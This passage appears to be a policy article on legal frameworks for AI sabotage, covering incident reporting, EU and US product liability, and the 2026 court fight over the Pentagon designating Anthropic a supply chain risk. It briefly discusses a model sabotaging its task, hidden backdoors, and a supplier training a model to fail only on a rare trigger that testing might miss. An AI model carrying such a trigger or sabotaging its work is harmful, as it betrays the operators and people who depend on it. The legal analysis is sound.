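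Standard Pentagon contract terms require many suppliers to report cyber incidents within 72 hours and to keep images of the affected systems for 90 days. These terms would probably cover an outsider's tampering with a model, but it is less clear whether they would cover a model that sabotaged its task without any break-in. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* mentions a Senate bill on incident reporting by large Pentagon AI suppliers, which might close some of this gap.

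### Liability

The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product, and covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. An injured patient has to show a defect, the harm and a link between them, but not that the manufacturer was careless. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a court can presume the defect or the link once the patient has shown that it is likely. The manufacturer's liability isn't reduced if a third party, such as a hacker, also contributed to the harm.

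American patients mostly sue under state law, accusing the hospital or doctor of negligence or the manufacturer of selling a defective product. Federal law blocks many claims over devices that passed the FDA's strictest review, but most AI devices went through a less strict one. A hospital that kept using a system after an alarm would have to justify that decision, and a dated record of the evidence and the threshold it used would help it do so.

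Victims of a military strike have far less recourse. American law bars claims against the government arising from wartime combat. Military contractors have a defence if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the product met them, and the contractor warned of dangers that it knew about and the government didn't. A contractor that concealed sabotage would fail the last condition.

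### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In 2026 two American courts considered how much evidence the Pentagon needs before it can exclude an AI supplier as a possible saboteur. They reached different results because they applied different laws.

The dispute began over Anthropic's contract terms, which let the military use Claude for work such as analysing foreign intelligence but ruled out lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon demanded permission for all lawful uses, and Anthropic refused to drop those two limits. On 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced the same day that the Pentagon would designate Anthropic a supply chain risk (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*,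 2026).

Hegseth relied on two statutes. One, 10 U.S.C. 3252, defines the risk as the possibility that "an adversary" may "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" a national security system. The other, 41 U.S.C. 4713, refers to "any person," rather than an adversary, who may "otherwise manipulate" a product, according to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*.

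The government's case rested on a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who had negotiated with Anthropic. He wrote that the company could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. He also warned that the military would be relying on a "black box" that might contain hidden biases or backdoors. As evidence that the company was hostile, he cited its contract demands, its statements to the press and an executive's questions about how the military had used Claude in one operation.

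Anthropic replied in a sworn declaration that once the military has deployed a model, the company can't see the military's prompts, alter the model or shut it down. To change Claude's behaviour, it would have to train and deliver a new model, which the Pentagon and its contractors test before use. Anthropic also told the Pentagon that it didn't object to the use the executive had questioned.

The government didn't rebut the technical evidence. In a declaration of 17 March, Michael said Anthropic's leaders were reasonably likely to alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. A week later he discussed only the risk from updates, and by the summer the government said it feared that Anthropic might deliver a "poisoned" new version.

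That fear is harder to dismiss than the original claim. A supplier could train a model to fail only on a rare trigger, and the Pentagon's tests might never include that trigger. But the same is true of other suppliers, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other black-box model, which left it arguing that it couldn't trust Anthropic.

Public criticism is weak evidence of planned sabotage. A company that strongly objects to its customer's plans may have more motive to sabotage them, but a company planning covert sabotage would have good reason to accept the contract quietly and keep its access.

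On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She held that section 3252 concerns covert, hostile acts, not open disagreement about contract terms, and found no "articulable basis" to suspect that the company would commit sabotage. She also found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech. An email that Michael sent Anthropic on 4 March, the day after the formal designation, counted against the Pentagon. He wrote of a new contract that "we are very close here".

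The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California also faulted the procedure. The law requires the secretary to determine in writing that less intrusive measures aren't reasonably available, but the record contained no discussion of such measures. Pentagon rules call for a risk assessment by the department's intelligence chief, but Michael had written it while he was negotiating with the company. Auditors responding to an alarm similarly need a record of the milder options and an assessor with no stake in the dispute.

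On 25 September the appeals court in Washington, D.C. upheld the exclusion under section 4713, two to one. The majority considered training Claude to decline certain tasks to be a way of manipulating the product. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas's conclusion that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design". The judges had no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions", but said that the law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

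Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the ruling applies even if Anthropic can't access a deployed model. The majority also accepted the Pentagon's preference for ending its use of Anthropic's products outright rather than slowly reviewing each system that used Claude.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that "manipulate" should cover only deceptive or subversive acts, as the words around it do. At the hearing in May, she had said she saw no "evidence of maliciousness", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. The National Law Review shares some of her concern, warning that the majority's reading could cover any software company that can cut off a customer for not paying.

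Neither court found that Anthropic had sabotaged Claude, and the government didn't need to show that it had, because both laws concern a future risk. The California ruling requires some reason to expect a hostile act. The Washington ruling requires only that the supplier can shape the product in ways that the Pentagon reasonably fears. That standard may work for choosing suppliers, but an auditor can't use it to determine whether a particular false target was deliberate.

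The Pentagon gave itself 180 days to remove Anthropic's products, including Claude. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, Anthropic pointed out that it was contradictory to require the company to keep supplying Claude for up to six months while banning other contractors from using it. The delay makes some sense if removing the software during a war would cause deaths, but it is harder to reconcile with a real fear that the company would interfere during an operation. In April the appeals court refused to suspend the exclusion, partly because it didn't want to manage the military's AI supply "during an active military conflict".

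On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November, as Foretek (2026) reports in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. In late November 2026, the exclusion under section 4713 was still in force, and the California court's injunction still blocked the designation under section 3252.
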